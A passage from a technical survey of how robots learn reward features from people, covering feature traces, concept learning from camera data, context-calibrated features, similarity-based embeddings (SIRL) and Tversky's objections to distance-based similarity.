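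Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a joint probability distribution over both the combinations and their weights from the demonstrations. Their prior favours few features but does not fix the number in advance. The algorithm repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding a component to a combination or adjusting a weight, and accepts or rejects each one based on how well the result fits the demonstrations and the prior.

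One of their tests uses a grid with coloured objects. The reward is 1 near both a first and a second colour, −2 near the first but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. No weighted sum of "near the first" and "near the second" can produce these values, so the algorithm has to combine these features. In one example it found four features, while Levine's algorithm produced 21. Two of the four were correct, but one of the others involved a third colour that has no effect on the true reward, and it received a large weight of −7.29. Joint inference can therefore also pick up spurious features.

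Choi and Kim also tested their method on 500 taxi trips in San Francisco. The routes it predicted shared 48.7% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 46.9% for the best method that only fitted weights to the supplied features. Both rival methods need only demonstrations from the people being modelled, and both produce features that an engineer can read. But an engineer still has to supply the components. If no component measures distance from the laptop, neither algorithm can construct that feature from joint angles.

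In multi-task learning, which can work from raw measurements, a network learns the rewards of many people or tasks at once, and its shared early layers become the representation. *Meta-learning* instead looks for a starting point from which a network can adapt to a new reward in a few training steps. Bobu and Liu's group object that these methods need a varied collection of rewards in advance, and that it is hard to decide how many people to include and how much to ask of each. This objection is strong for a new household robot with one owner, but much weaker for language models, whose developers already collect comparisons from many people. Barreto and colleagues report that their method's advantage over a single shared reward grows with the number of people who give feedback and with how much they disagree. Where data from many people exist, multi-task learning is probably the strongest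 alternative to separate feature teaching.

The remaining option is to train one network end to end on as much data as possible. Nobody has to name the features or choose how many to use, and the network may find features that people use but can't describe. Bobu and colleagues reply that robotics lacks the large, varied datasets behind the successes in language and vision. Their 2024 objection will weaken as robot datasets grow, but only if the new data break the correlations that matter.

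### Fitting everything at once

Joint learning doesn't have to rely on task input alone. If $D_F$ is the representation input and $D_T$ is the task input, a Bayesian learner can use both:

$$P(\phi, \theta \mid D_F, D_T) \propto P(D_F \mid \phi)\,P(D_T \mid \phi, \theta)\,P(\phi, \theta)$$

If the models of both kinds of input are correct and the computation is exact, this learner loses nothing by fitting $\phi$ and $\theta$ together. A two-stage learner picks the best $\phi$ from $D_F$ and then fits only $\theta$ to $D_T$, so it ignores uncertainty about the features and any information in $D_T$ about them.

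In the mug example, a person might teach the robot a distance feature with traces that leave it unclear whether height above the laptop counts. The traces make straight-line distance 60% likely and horizontal distance 40% likely. The person then makes five choices between paths. Each choice has a probability of 0.9 if they care about horizontal distance and 0.5 if they care about straight-line distance. The joint learner uses these choices to raise the probability of horizontal distance to 93%. The two-stage learner fixed the feature as straight-line distance before the choices were made, so it can't use them to revise the feature.

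Joint learning can do worse when the model of the person is wrong. Suppose the person cares about straight-line distance but watches videos filmed from above, where they can't see height. Their five choices follow horizontal distance, so the joint learner rejects the correct feature with 93% confidence. The two-stage learner keeps the correct feature, although it may learn a poor weight for it. Two stages also have practical advantages, because exact inference over all possible feature functions is infeasible, and a robot that keeps its features fixed doesn't have to relearn them for every person.

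Two-stage learning is therefore a practical approximation. The four claims support asking people for representation input, but they don't show that the robot should ignore task input when it learns the features.

*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares training a representation first with training the whole system jointly from the start. It studies robot policies, which choose actions directly, instead of rewards, and its features are not taught by people. Both schedules used the same demonstrations and ran for 30,000 updates. One trained everything jointly throughout, while the other spent the first 3,000 updates adapting only the part that models video, then trained everything jointly. The policy trained in stages controlled the robot better, especially under conditions that differed from training. This is evidence for learning the representation first, but not for freezing it, since the second stage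 could still change it.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some support to learning from both kinds of signal at once. Its model learns to score edited images from both rankings and written evaluations of them. Compared with a baseline, this nearly doubled the representation's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. A higher rank can mean that the model retained more of what matters or more irrelevant content, so it doesn't establish that the features are closer to people's.

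### When the first stage loses a feature

A reward learned on a frozen representation can depend only on the information that representation keeps. If the representation has lost the mug's height, no number of further comparisons can teach the robot that a person wants the mug kept low.

Errors in a partly correct representation also persist as the person gives more examples. In the bound for shared features, new examples reduce the term $k/n_2$ but not the term $dk/(n_1T)$, so in the illustration above the bound falls from $0.15\sigma^2$ towards $0.05\sigma^2$ but never below it. Bobu and Liu's group saw an extreme case in simulation. When they trained the arm's representation on only 100 similarity judgments and froze it, the learned rewards predicted preferences no better than chance.

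One remedy, called unfreezing, is to let the second stage adjust the features. The robot can then recover lost information from the raw measurements, but it can also pick up spurious correlations from the task input. The quality of the first stage determines which effect is larger. In the same simulations, the representation trained on similarity judgments generally worked better frozen, while those trained in other ways worked better unfrozen.

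Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the second stage's data matter too. They froze a pretrained network that processes images and text, then trained a small linear scoring layer on top. When each training pair was a caption and a copy with an error added, such as a red fence described as blue, the frozen network did as well as one trained in full. With 15,000 curated preference pairs, unfreezing the network raised accuracy on a standard test by 11 percentage points, to 61%. One plausible reason is that an altered caption differs from the original in one fact that the network already represents, while the answers in a preference pair differ in many ways.

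Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal rewards. Li and colleagues trained two scoring layers on the same frozen network, using different halves of the altered captions. The layers scored the same on the standard test but differed by 6.4 percentage points on a test of hallucinations, or false claims about an image. Someone deciding whether to freeze a robot's features should therefore compare the frozen and unfrozen versions in situations where the correlations in the training data don't hold.

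## Teaching features one at a time

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people teach a robot a feature by moving its arm. The person gives the robot a *feature trace*, a path along which the value of one feature falls steadily. To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the arm directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. People could instead label each state with a number, but they are imprecise at this and the robot would need a great many labels.

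The feature here is the mug's closeness to the laptop, whereas earlier examples used its distance from the laptop. Someone who wants the mug kept away from the laptop therefore gives this feature a negative weight.

### From traces to a feature

The method assumes that the feature never rises along a trace, that every trace starts at the feature's highest value, and that every trace ends at its lowest. People only roughly keep to this, so the robot treats the order of the states as noisy evidence. It trains a small neural network $\phi$, which takes a state and returns the feature's value, to minimise two losses. The ordering loss is

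$$L_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{(s,\,s')} \log \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in which $s$ comes before $s'$ on the same trace. This is the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards. If the network gives the earlier state 0.8 and the later one 0.3, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If it gives them the opposite values, the pair adds 0.97.

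The ordering loss never compares states from different traces. The network could let one trace fall from 10 to 6 and another from 5 to 1, and then a state well clear of the laptop, at the end of the first trace, would rank above a state directly over it. The equivalence loss prevents this:

$$L_{\text{equiv}} = -\sum_{(s,\,s')} \log \frac{e^{\phi(s)+\phi(s')}}{\left(e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}\right)^2}$$

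Here the sum runs over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends. A pair with equal values adds 1.39, the minimum, and a pair whose values differ by 1 adds 1.63.

Ten traces of 50 states each give $10 \times 1{,}225 = 12{,}250$ ordered pairs. The traces can be paired with each other in 45 ways, and each pairing gives two starts that should be equal and two ends that should be equal, for a total of 90 equal pairs. With so few equal pairs, training could produce a network that ignores them. Bobu and colleagues therefore entered each one five times and multiplied the equivalence loss by 10, so that the 90 pairs count as 4,500.

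The network has to give all the end points the same value, which also lets people teach a feature's shape. One feature in the experiments is closeness to a person, which extends three times as far in front of them as to their side. The teacher moves the arm a long way when it starts in front of the person's face and a shorter way when it moves off to the side. The network learns the oval outline from where these movements end.

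For some features, no path falls steadily from the highest value to the lowest. In these cases, the teacher can give a trace's starting or ending value as a percentage of the full range.

A trace gives the order of its states' values but not how far apart those values are. Suppose the true value is 1 above the laptop, 0.5 halfway out and 0 clear of it. A network that outputs 1, 0.9 and 0 still orders every pair correctly. A path that spends two steps halfway out has a true total of 1, and so does a path that spends one step above the laptop and one clear of it. But the learned totals are 1.8 and 1, and no weight except zero can make them equal. The losses favour some spacings over others, but the order of the states doesn't determine which spacing is right.

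### Adding the feature to the reward

A person can use traces to build a reward from scratch. They teach the features one at a time, and the robot adds each one to its list. They then give a few demonstrations, and the robot uses the maximum entropy method from the first section to fit one weight per feature.

The robot can also ask for traces when a correction shows that its list of features is incomplete. If its estimate of the rationality parameter $\beta$ falls below a threshold, it stops, asks the person to teach the missing feature, and adds that feature with a weight of zero. It then uses the correction it couldn't explain to update the weights.

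In the earlier example, a push away from the laptop wrongly raised the weight on height from 0 to 1. The same push lowered the new feature, closeness (1 minus laptop distance), from 0.7 to 0.3. With the same step size of 5, the weight on closeness moves from 0 to $5 \times (0.3 - 0.7) = -2$. This version of the update changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, so the weight on height stays at 0.

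### Experiments on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the learned features on a seven-jointed robot arm. Someone who knew how the algorithm worked taught the arm six features: height above the table, cup uprightness, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in a position the robot had not seen, closeness to a person, and a feature whose value is high above either of two objects and somewhat lower between them. The researchers recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the unseen laptop position and the two objects, and trained networks on random subsets of these. They compared each network with the true feature on 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace.

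The learned features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough to teach table height and laptop closeness. With ten traces, the network learned only the general shape of the two-object feature.

The cause seems to have been spurious correlation. In these tests the network received either 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects or nine giving the gripper's orientation, depending on which the feature needed. When it received all 36, accuracy fell, most of all for the unseen laptop position and for closeness to a person. For the two-object feature, cutting the 27 numbers to the nine relevant ones let the network learn the fine detail. An automatic test chose correctly between positions and orientation about 85% of the time. Representation input can therefore still lead to spurious correlations, as in the kitchen example. If the wrist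 turns as the arm moves outwards, a network can fit the traces by measuring the wrist's rotation.

They then compared the full rewards learned with the feature method to those from deep IRL, in which a network learned from demonstrations alone. In three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. Deep IRL also received the two known features. With ten inputs each, the feature method had about 310 states from traces, plus corrections, and deep IRL had about 610 states from demonstrations chosen to be informative. The feature method's rewards were closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its rewards improved steadily with more traces, while deep IRL's showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The feature method's paths also scored better under the true reward when the robot planned between 100 random pairs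 of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

In the harder setting, the robot started with no features at all.

| Features in the true reward | Feature method | Deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Table height | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Table height, laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Table height, laptop, person | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

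The feature method again learned more accurate rewards overall (p < 0.0001), though deep IRL eventually learned the reward that depended only on table height. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Across all three tasks, there was no significant difference in how well the planned paths scored. The difference became significant (p = 0.0097) only when the researchers left out the one-feature task, which they decided to do after seeing the first result.

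Counting states is also a rough way to equalise human effort. A demonstration may be harder to give than a trace of the same length because it has to satisfy the whole reward at once. But someone teaching three features has to plan three sets of traces. The baseline represents only one alternative approach, and the experiments did not include multi-task learning or a joint model that learns from both traces and demonstrations.

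### What happened when novices taught

Twelve people took part in an online study of the same method. They couldn't use the real arm because of the pandemic, so they dragged a simulated one with a mouse. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. They practised on one feature and saw how well it had been learned. They then taught three more, height above the table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person, using ten traces for each feature.

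The features participants taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but with 12 people a real difference could easily go undetected. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to make them with a mouse.

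The researchers then learned rewards from the novices' features. When the robot lacked only one feature, a novice's version of it still gave more accurate rewards than deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. When every feature came from a novice, the advantage over deep IRL was no longer significant.

One likely reason is that in the first case the robot already had an exact version of the other feature that mattered. The two features had equal weight, so half of the reward was right from the start, whereas in the second case every part contained some error. The comparison favoured deep IRL because all its data came from experts using the real arm, though experts also gave the corrections and demonstrations that set the feature method's weights. The study therefore does not show whether a novice could teach a whole reward this way,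 and people moving a real arm might do better or worse.

### Asking about features

If the robot already has a list of candidate features, it can ask which ones matter. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot does something and asks whether that was correct. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether it can pour salt from any height.

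In one experiment, people played a robot learning a simple task from a human instructor. About 82% of their questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. In a second experiment, people taught a humanoid robot called Simon and rated its questions. Georgia Tech reports that 72% of the participants called the feature queries the smartest. These figures show that people find such questions natural, but they don't measure whether a robot learns more from them.

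A feature query can sometimes be very efficient, though. In the kitchen, comparisons could not distinguish the weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on laptop distance and cup uprightness. If the robot asks whether the cup's uprightness matters and the person says no, only (2, 0) remains. But the robot can ask this only if it can already measure uprightness and describe it in words the person understands the same way.

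### Learning concepts from camera data

In the trace experiments, the robot had the position of every object. A robot in a home has to work from its sensors, often a depth camera. The camera produces a *point cloud*, a set of thousands of points on the visible surfaces of objects. Teaching a feature directly from point clouds would take far more labels than most people would give.

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by using a simulator, which provides the exact position, orientation and size of every object. A person looks at simulated scenes and labels each one, for example 1 if the mug is near the can and 0 if it isn't. A small network learns the concept from these labels and the simulator's measurements. It then labels 80,000 new simulated scenes, and a larger network learns to predict those labels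 from the scenes' point clouds. Only the larger network runs on the real robot.

Random scenes make poor questions for many concepts because they contain few positive examples. Two objects placed at random, for instance, are rarely one above the other. For seven of the nine concepts in the experiments, random scenes contained only about eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones. The robot therefore mixed random scenes with scenes for which its current network's predictions were uncertain and with altered copies of the rarer kind of example. It also asked three feature queries at the start: whether the concept involves a single object, whether the objects' absolute or relative positions matter, and whether size matters. The answers let the robot drop irrelevant measurements, which sped up learning for all nine concepts.

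After 500 labels, the final networks classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained directly on point clouds eventually reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts. On the other six, which depend on things like the direction a mug faces, it did no better than chance. Bobu and colleagues also used the concepts on a real robot arm, which found good positions for objects it had not seen before, although the arm sometimes made them collide.

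An expert needed two minutes to label 100 scenes, so 500 labels take about ten minutes. Arranging 100 scenes by hand took ten minutes. The robot learned more from each arranged scene than from each labelled one, but with feature queries, performance levelled off only after 200 to 300 arranged scenes, which still take 20 to 30 minutes to produce.

The labels in the experiments came from a program that knew the true concept. The method still worked reasonably well when the researchers flipped up to about 10% of the labels at random, but they warn that people's mistakes may not be random. Someone who consistently calls a tilted mug upright would teach the small network the wrong boundary, and the network would repeat the mistake across the 80,000 scenes.

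### Naming and isolating a feature

All of these methods need a person who knows which feature they want to teach. In the trace study, the researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of each, so nobody had to work out which feature was missing after the robot did something they disliked. Bobu and colleagues list whether people can do this as an open question, and add that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for anyone to know what traces to give. If people can't name their features, the robot can instead ask them which trajectories seem alike.

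The person also has to separate the feature from everything else that changes. Suppose someone teaching closeness to the laptop starts every trace 50 centimetres above it and lowers the arm to the table while moving it outwards. Height then falls from the same start value to the same end value in every trace, so a network that measured only height would satisfy both losses as well as one that measured closeness. Starting from different heights solves this, which is why the researchers taught participants to vary their traces. In the kitchen, however, even a careful teacher couldn't separate closeness from the tilt of the cup.

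A robot could also check a new feature before using it. The researchers suggest that it estimate $\beta$ again to see whether the longer list of features now explains the person's behaviour, or show the person the learned feature and let them reject it.

### When the meaning depends on context

Even a well-taught feature can matter more in some situations than in others. An empty mug can go right over the laptop, but a full one should stay well away. A weighted sum with laptop distance and mug fullness as separate features can't express this, because increasing the distance from 0.2 to 0.8 would add the same reward however full the mug was.

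Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle this with *calibrated features*. A separate network for each feature takes the original feature value and the whole state, and returns an adjusted value:

$$\phi'_i(s) = f_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

For the mug, one suitable function is $\phi' = 1 - c\,(1 - d)$, where $d$ is the distance from the laptop and $c$ is how full the mug is, both scaled from 0 to 1. The function equals 1 at every distance when the mug is empty, and equals $d$ when it is full. If the person's weight on this feature is 4 in both cases, increasing the distance from 0.2 to 0.8 adds nothing to the reward when the mug is empty and 2.4 when it is full.

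To learn $f_i$, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, given the context. The person can also answer that the two are equal. They might say this of two positions near a stove that is off, which teaches the robot that distance from the stove doesn't matter when it is off. The network trains on these answers with the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody has to specify which parts of the state make up the context.

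The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings, where an arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil. The context includes the stove's heat and, depending on the setting, the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. The baseline was a multi-task method that learned a shared representation from preferences under up to 50 different rewards. In the first stage, both methods received 100 questions if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. Both then learned new rewards from a few comparisons. The table shows the share of test pairs each method ranked correctly, averaged over the settings.

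| Features affected by context | Comparisons for the new reward | Calibrated features | Best multi-task baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 80% | 68% |
| One | 10 | 84% | 73% |
| All three | 5 | 80% | 74% |
| All three | 10 | 83% | 76% |

The advantage is smaller in the lower half of the table, which is the fairer test. When context affected one feature, the researchers told their method which one it was, so all 100 of its questions were about that feature. The baseline had to spread its 100 questions over whole rewards, so with 50 rewards it could ask only two about each. The simulated people also suited the method because their true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many preference comparisons as the baselines for the same accuracy, but this reduction applies only after the first stage, where both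 methods asked the same number of questions.

Calibrated features worked better frozen than unfrozen, as the representation trained on similarity judgments generally did in the previous section. The multi-task representation did better unfrozen once it had more data.

Twelve people then taught a robot, in person, how stove heat should affect its distance from the stove and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. They answered 100 questions about each, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. They then rated pictures of the features, rather than the robot's behavior, on a scale from 4 to 28. The original features averaged 12.3. Calibrated features averaged 19.4 after 25 answers, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 50.

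Participants also disagreed about how context should affect each feature. For distance from a person, six gave the same general rule that sharper utensils should stay farther away. The other six described five variations, such as a safety zone that no utensil may enter. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own rule. At least one participant wanted the arm kept from directly above the stove even when it was off. These differences weaken the argument that one household can reuse what another has taught. People may share a feature such as stove distance but still need to teach their own rules for how heat affects it.

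The method can only use context that the robot can observe, which may not include whose mug it is carrying. It also needs a starting list of understandable features, which could come from traces.

In simulation, the learned features sometimes stayed relevant when they should not have, for instance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The heat settings were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the robot almost never asked about a stove that was completely off. The problem did not appear in the user study, where each context had only a few possible settings. For continuous contexts, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest choosing questions more actively, or collecting dense data within one important context, as feature traces do. For example, a person could set the stove to "off" and move the arm around to show that nothing changes.

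## Learning the whole representation from similarity judgments

Someone who dislikes the way a robot carries their mug may not know which feature the robot is missing, so they can't give traces for it. They can usually still say which of the robot's movements look alike. In Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), Bobu and colleagues show a person three trajectories at a time and ask which two are most similar. A neural network learns an embedding from the answers, so the person doesn't have to name features or teach them separately. The robot then fits a reward on top of that embedding.

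### From choices to an embedding

The robot could instead ask people to score the similarity of two trajectories from 1 to 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 4. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares people's and language models' judgments about words, gives this mismatch as a reason for using triplets. A yes-or-no question about similarity has the same problem, because people differ in how alike two trajectories must be before they say yes.

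The network $\phi$ turns a whole trajectory into a short vector, and the distance $d$ between two trajectories is the squared straight-line distance between their vectors. If the person picks $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and leaves out $\tau_3$, the answer adds this much to the training loss:

$$L = \max\big(d(\tau_1,\tau_2) - d(\tau_1,\tau_3) + m,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(\tau_1,\tau_2) - d(\tau_2,\tau_3) + m,\ 0\big)$$

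Each term uses one of the two chosen trajectories as an *anchor* and is zero only when the other is closer to it than $\tau_3$ is, by at least the margin $m$. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the network puts $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ at a distance of 0.2, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ at 0.5, and $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ at 0.9. The first term is $0.2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2$. The second is $0.2 - 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.2$, which the formula replaces with 0, so the loss is 0.2. Training will pull $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ together and push $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ apart. If the loss used only $\tau_2$ as an anchor, it would already be zero, and $\tau_3$ could stay too close to $\tau_1$.

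Without the margin, a network that gave every trajectory the same vector would have zero loss. A margin of 0.5 adds 1 to that network's loss for each answer. Multiplying all three distances in the example by 5/3 brings the loss to zero without changing their order, so the margin doesn't measure how different two trajectories look to the person.

The robot then freezes the embedding, asks the person for preferences between pairs of trajectories, and fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model. In the experiments, this reward was a small network with two hidden layers, so it could combine the embedding's numbers in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

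### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated environments. In the easier one, a robot crosses a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, past two obstacles and a laptop. The simulated person cares about the distance to each of these objects and the angle at which the robot holds its cup. The network's input is 19 numbers, made up of the two coordinates of each of nine squares and the final angle. If the robot moves one square at a time, there are only 70 routes between two opposite corners, each with seven possible angles.

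The harder environment is the simulated arm described earlier, which has 2,037 input numbers. Its four true features are height above the table, cup uprightness, horizontal distance to a laptop and distance to a person. The researchers made varied trajectories by planning the shortest path between each of 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, then bending these paths at up to three points.

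All the networks in the comparison produced six numbers per trajectory, and the methods that learned from people each received $N$ answers.

| Method | What the embedding learns from |
|---|---|
| SIRL | $N$ similarity judgments |
| SIRL with pretraining | Reconstructing trajectories, then $N$ similarity judgments |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructing trajectories, with no human input |
| Multi-task preferences | $N$ preferences, divided among 10 or 50 simulated people |
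| Single-person preferences | $N$ preferences from one simulated person who weights all four features equally |
| Random | Nothing |

The researchers used two measures. For *feature prediction error*, they froze the embedding, fitted a linear regression from it to the four true features, and averaged the squared error on trajectories held out from the regression. This is close to the error term in the earlier alignment formula, whose penalty on dimensions would be the same for every method here.

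*Test preference accuracy* is the share of held-out preferences that a reward built on the embedding predicts correctly, and guessing would score 50%. The researchers drew 20 random sets of weights on the true features, trained a separate reward for each set using 10 to 190 preferences, and averaged the results.

With enough similarity judgments, SIRL did better than every baseline on both measures in both environments. In the grid, 100 judgments gave about the same preference accuracy as 1,000. For the arm, rewards built on 100 judgments were no better than guessing. With 100 preferences, the embeddings trained on preferences did about as well as untrained ones. SIRL outperformed the baselines only at 500 and 1,000 judgments. Pretraining the network to reconstruct trajectories helped SIRL in the grid but hurt it on the arm, where the autoencoder was itself a poor representation. Bobu and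 colleagues suspect that reconstruction works poorly when the input is large and many of its numbers are correlated.

The random network often predicted preferences better than networks trained on earlier preferences. This is less surprising given that the second stage could adjust every embedding except SIRL's. For a random network, that means training a whole reward from scratch on the new person's preferences. Networks trained on other preferences may start with spurious features that a few new comparisons can't remove. With 1,000 preferences divided among 50 people, each reward was also learned from only 20 comparisons.

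The simulated people suited SIRL because they always picked the two trajectories that were closest in the four true features, as the loss assumes. The accuracy measure is also limited, because the test trajectories came from the same source as the training ones. Tien's spinning arm showed that a reward can pass this kind of test and still fail once a robot maximises it, and Bobu and colleagues did not have a robot plan with the learned rewards.

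*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) later tested SIRL in simulation as a way to rank alternative goals by their similarity to the one a simulated person wanted. SIRL put the person's favourite alternative first 12 times, compared with 9 each for a language model and a pretrained embedding. The paper acknowledges that SIRL had an advantage because it learned from the simulated person's internal states and the other two did not.

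### Ten people and two features

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background, and simplified the arm's task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity questions on a screen, where they could rotate the view and replay the movements. The researchers then gave each participant a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high, and asked for 100 preferences that fit it.

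One shared embedding, trained on all 1,000 similarity judgments, had about half the feature prediction error of a random network (p < 0.0001). The researchers then trained rewards on 70% of each person's preferences and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with an embedding trained only on the other nine people's judgments, and with simulated preferences. SIRL beat the random network each time. The last column, calculated from the F values, is the share of the variation in accuracy explained by the choice of embedding.

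| Test | F(1, 18) | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Own preferences, embedding from the other nine people | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated preferences | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

The second row matters most for the idea of teaching features once and sharing them. Accuracy was almost the same for people who had contributed nothing to the embedding as for people who had helped train it. But the evidence is modest, with ten people and two p-values not far below 0.05, and Bobu and colleagues say the effect was much smaller than in simulation.

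The comparison also gave SIRL more human input. Each participant supplied 100 similarity judgments and 70 training preferences, while the random network used only the preferences. A reward trained from scratch on 170 preferences per person would have been a fairer comparison. In simulation, SIRL beat methods that learned their embeddings from the same number of answers, but the researchers did not repeat those comparisons with real people.

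A more basic limitation is that the researchers told everyone which two features mattered before asking about similarity. They admit that they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore shows that people can convey two features they already have in mind. The main reason to prefer similarity judgments to traces is that they could bring out features people can't name, which the study doesn't show. When people can name the features, traces may require much less effort, since an expert in the previous section needed only four traces to teach table height and another four for laptop closeness.

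### Distances without separate features

SIRL's central premise is that two behaviours look similar to a person if and only if they are similar in the features that matter to that person. Even if this is true, similarity judgments only constrain the distances between trajectories, so they don't determine which direction in the embedding represents which feature.

Take the two features laptop distance, $x_1$, and height, $x_2$. An embedding could store them directly or as the mixtures

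$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

This rotates the space without changing any distance, so no number of similarity judgments can distinguish the two embeddings. The robot can still learn the right reward because different weights can make up for the mixing, as with the sum and difference in the alignment example.

However, neither $u$ nor $v$ is laptop distance, so the robot can't tell the person what it has learned, ask whether one feature matters, or drop only that feature. In the user study, rewards were slightly more accurate for the six people whose scenarios involved both features. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the embedding had mixed the two.

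Similarity judgments about kitchen trajectories can't separate laptop distance from cup uprightness either, so the robot has to show trajectories in which one changes without the other. A simulator helps because the arm can take odd routes there that it would never need in the kitchen.

### When the features conflict

The premise is easy to apply when two trajectories match in everything that matters and the third differs. Often none of them match. Consider three paths:

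| Path | Laptop distance | Height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A and B match in laptop distance, and A and C match in height. If both features count equally, the two pairs are equally similar. Suppose instead that people scale each feature by how much they care about it. The first person in the mug example has weights of 4 on distance and −1 on height. For them, the squared difference is 0.16 between A and B and 2.56 between A and C, so they pick A and B as the more similar pair. The second person has weights of 0.5 and −4, so the squared differences are 2.56 and 0.04, and they pick A and C.

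No embedding can fit both answers. With a margin of 0.5, the two together always add at least 1 to the loss. If the robot learns only from the second person, it will shrink laptop distance to an eighth of the scale of height, where the network's errors may hide it. That would matter if this person later put a new laptop on the table. Such conflicts may explain why some participants in the study reported difficulty with trade-offs.

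People may also notice things that have nothing to do with the features. Some participants found the flat screen misleading and judged the same trajectories differently from different viewpoints. The interface drew each path as a line. Participants found this helpful, but it may also have encouraged them to compare the shapes of the lines.

### Tversky's objections

Psychologists were arguing about whether distances can represent similarity long before robots asked about it. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed describing objects as sets of features instead of points in a space. If $X$ and $Y$ are the feature sets of objects $x$ and $y$, the similarity of $x$ to $y$ is

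$$s(x,y) = c_1 f(X \cap Y) - c_2 f(X \setminus Y) - c_3 f(Y \setminus X)$$

Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features raise the similarity of two objects, and features that only one of them has lower it. When asked how similar $x$ is to $y$, people focus on $x$, so $c_2$ is larger than $c_3$.

Similarity can then depend on the direction of the comparison, whereas distance is always the same both ways. Suppose a toy train has three features, a real train has those three and seven more, and each feature counts as 1. With $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 0.8$ and $c_3 = 0.2$, the similarity of the toy to the real train is $3 - 0.2 \times 7 = 1.6$, while that of the real train to the toy is $3 - 0.8 \times 7 = -2.6$. In Tversky's experiments, 66 of 69 people preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Ratings of 21 pairs of countries showed the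 same asymmetry, but Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* reports that it averaged only 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 20.

This objection has little effect on SIRL. In Tversky's model the asymmetry disappears when $c_2$ equals $c_3$, and he expects them to be equal when people judge how similar two things are to each other. SIRL uses this kind of question. The asymmetry could return if people were instead given one trajectory and asked which of two others is more like it.

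In another of his examples, which is more troubling, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. In an embedding, two things that are both very close to a third can't be far from each other. Bobu and colleagues also assume that behaviours will look different if even one important feature differs, yet Jamaica and Cuba seem alike despite their different politics. Someone might likewise group two paths because both stay low, and overlook that only one avoids the laptop.

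Similarity also depends on what else is on show. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria and changed one of the options:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

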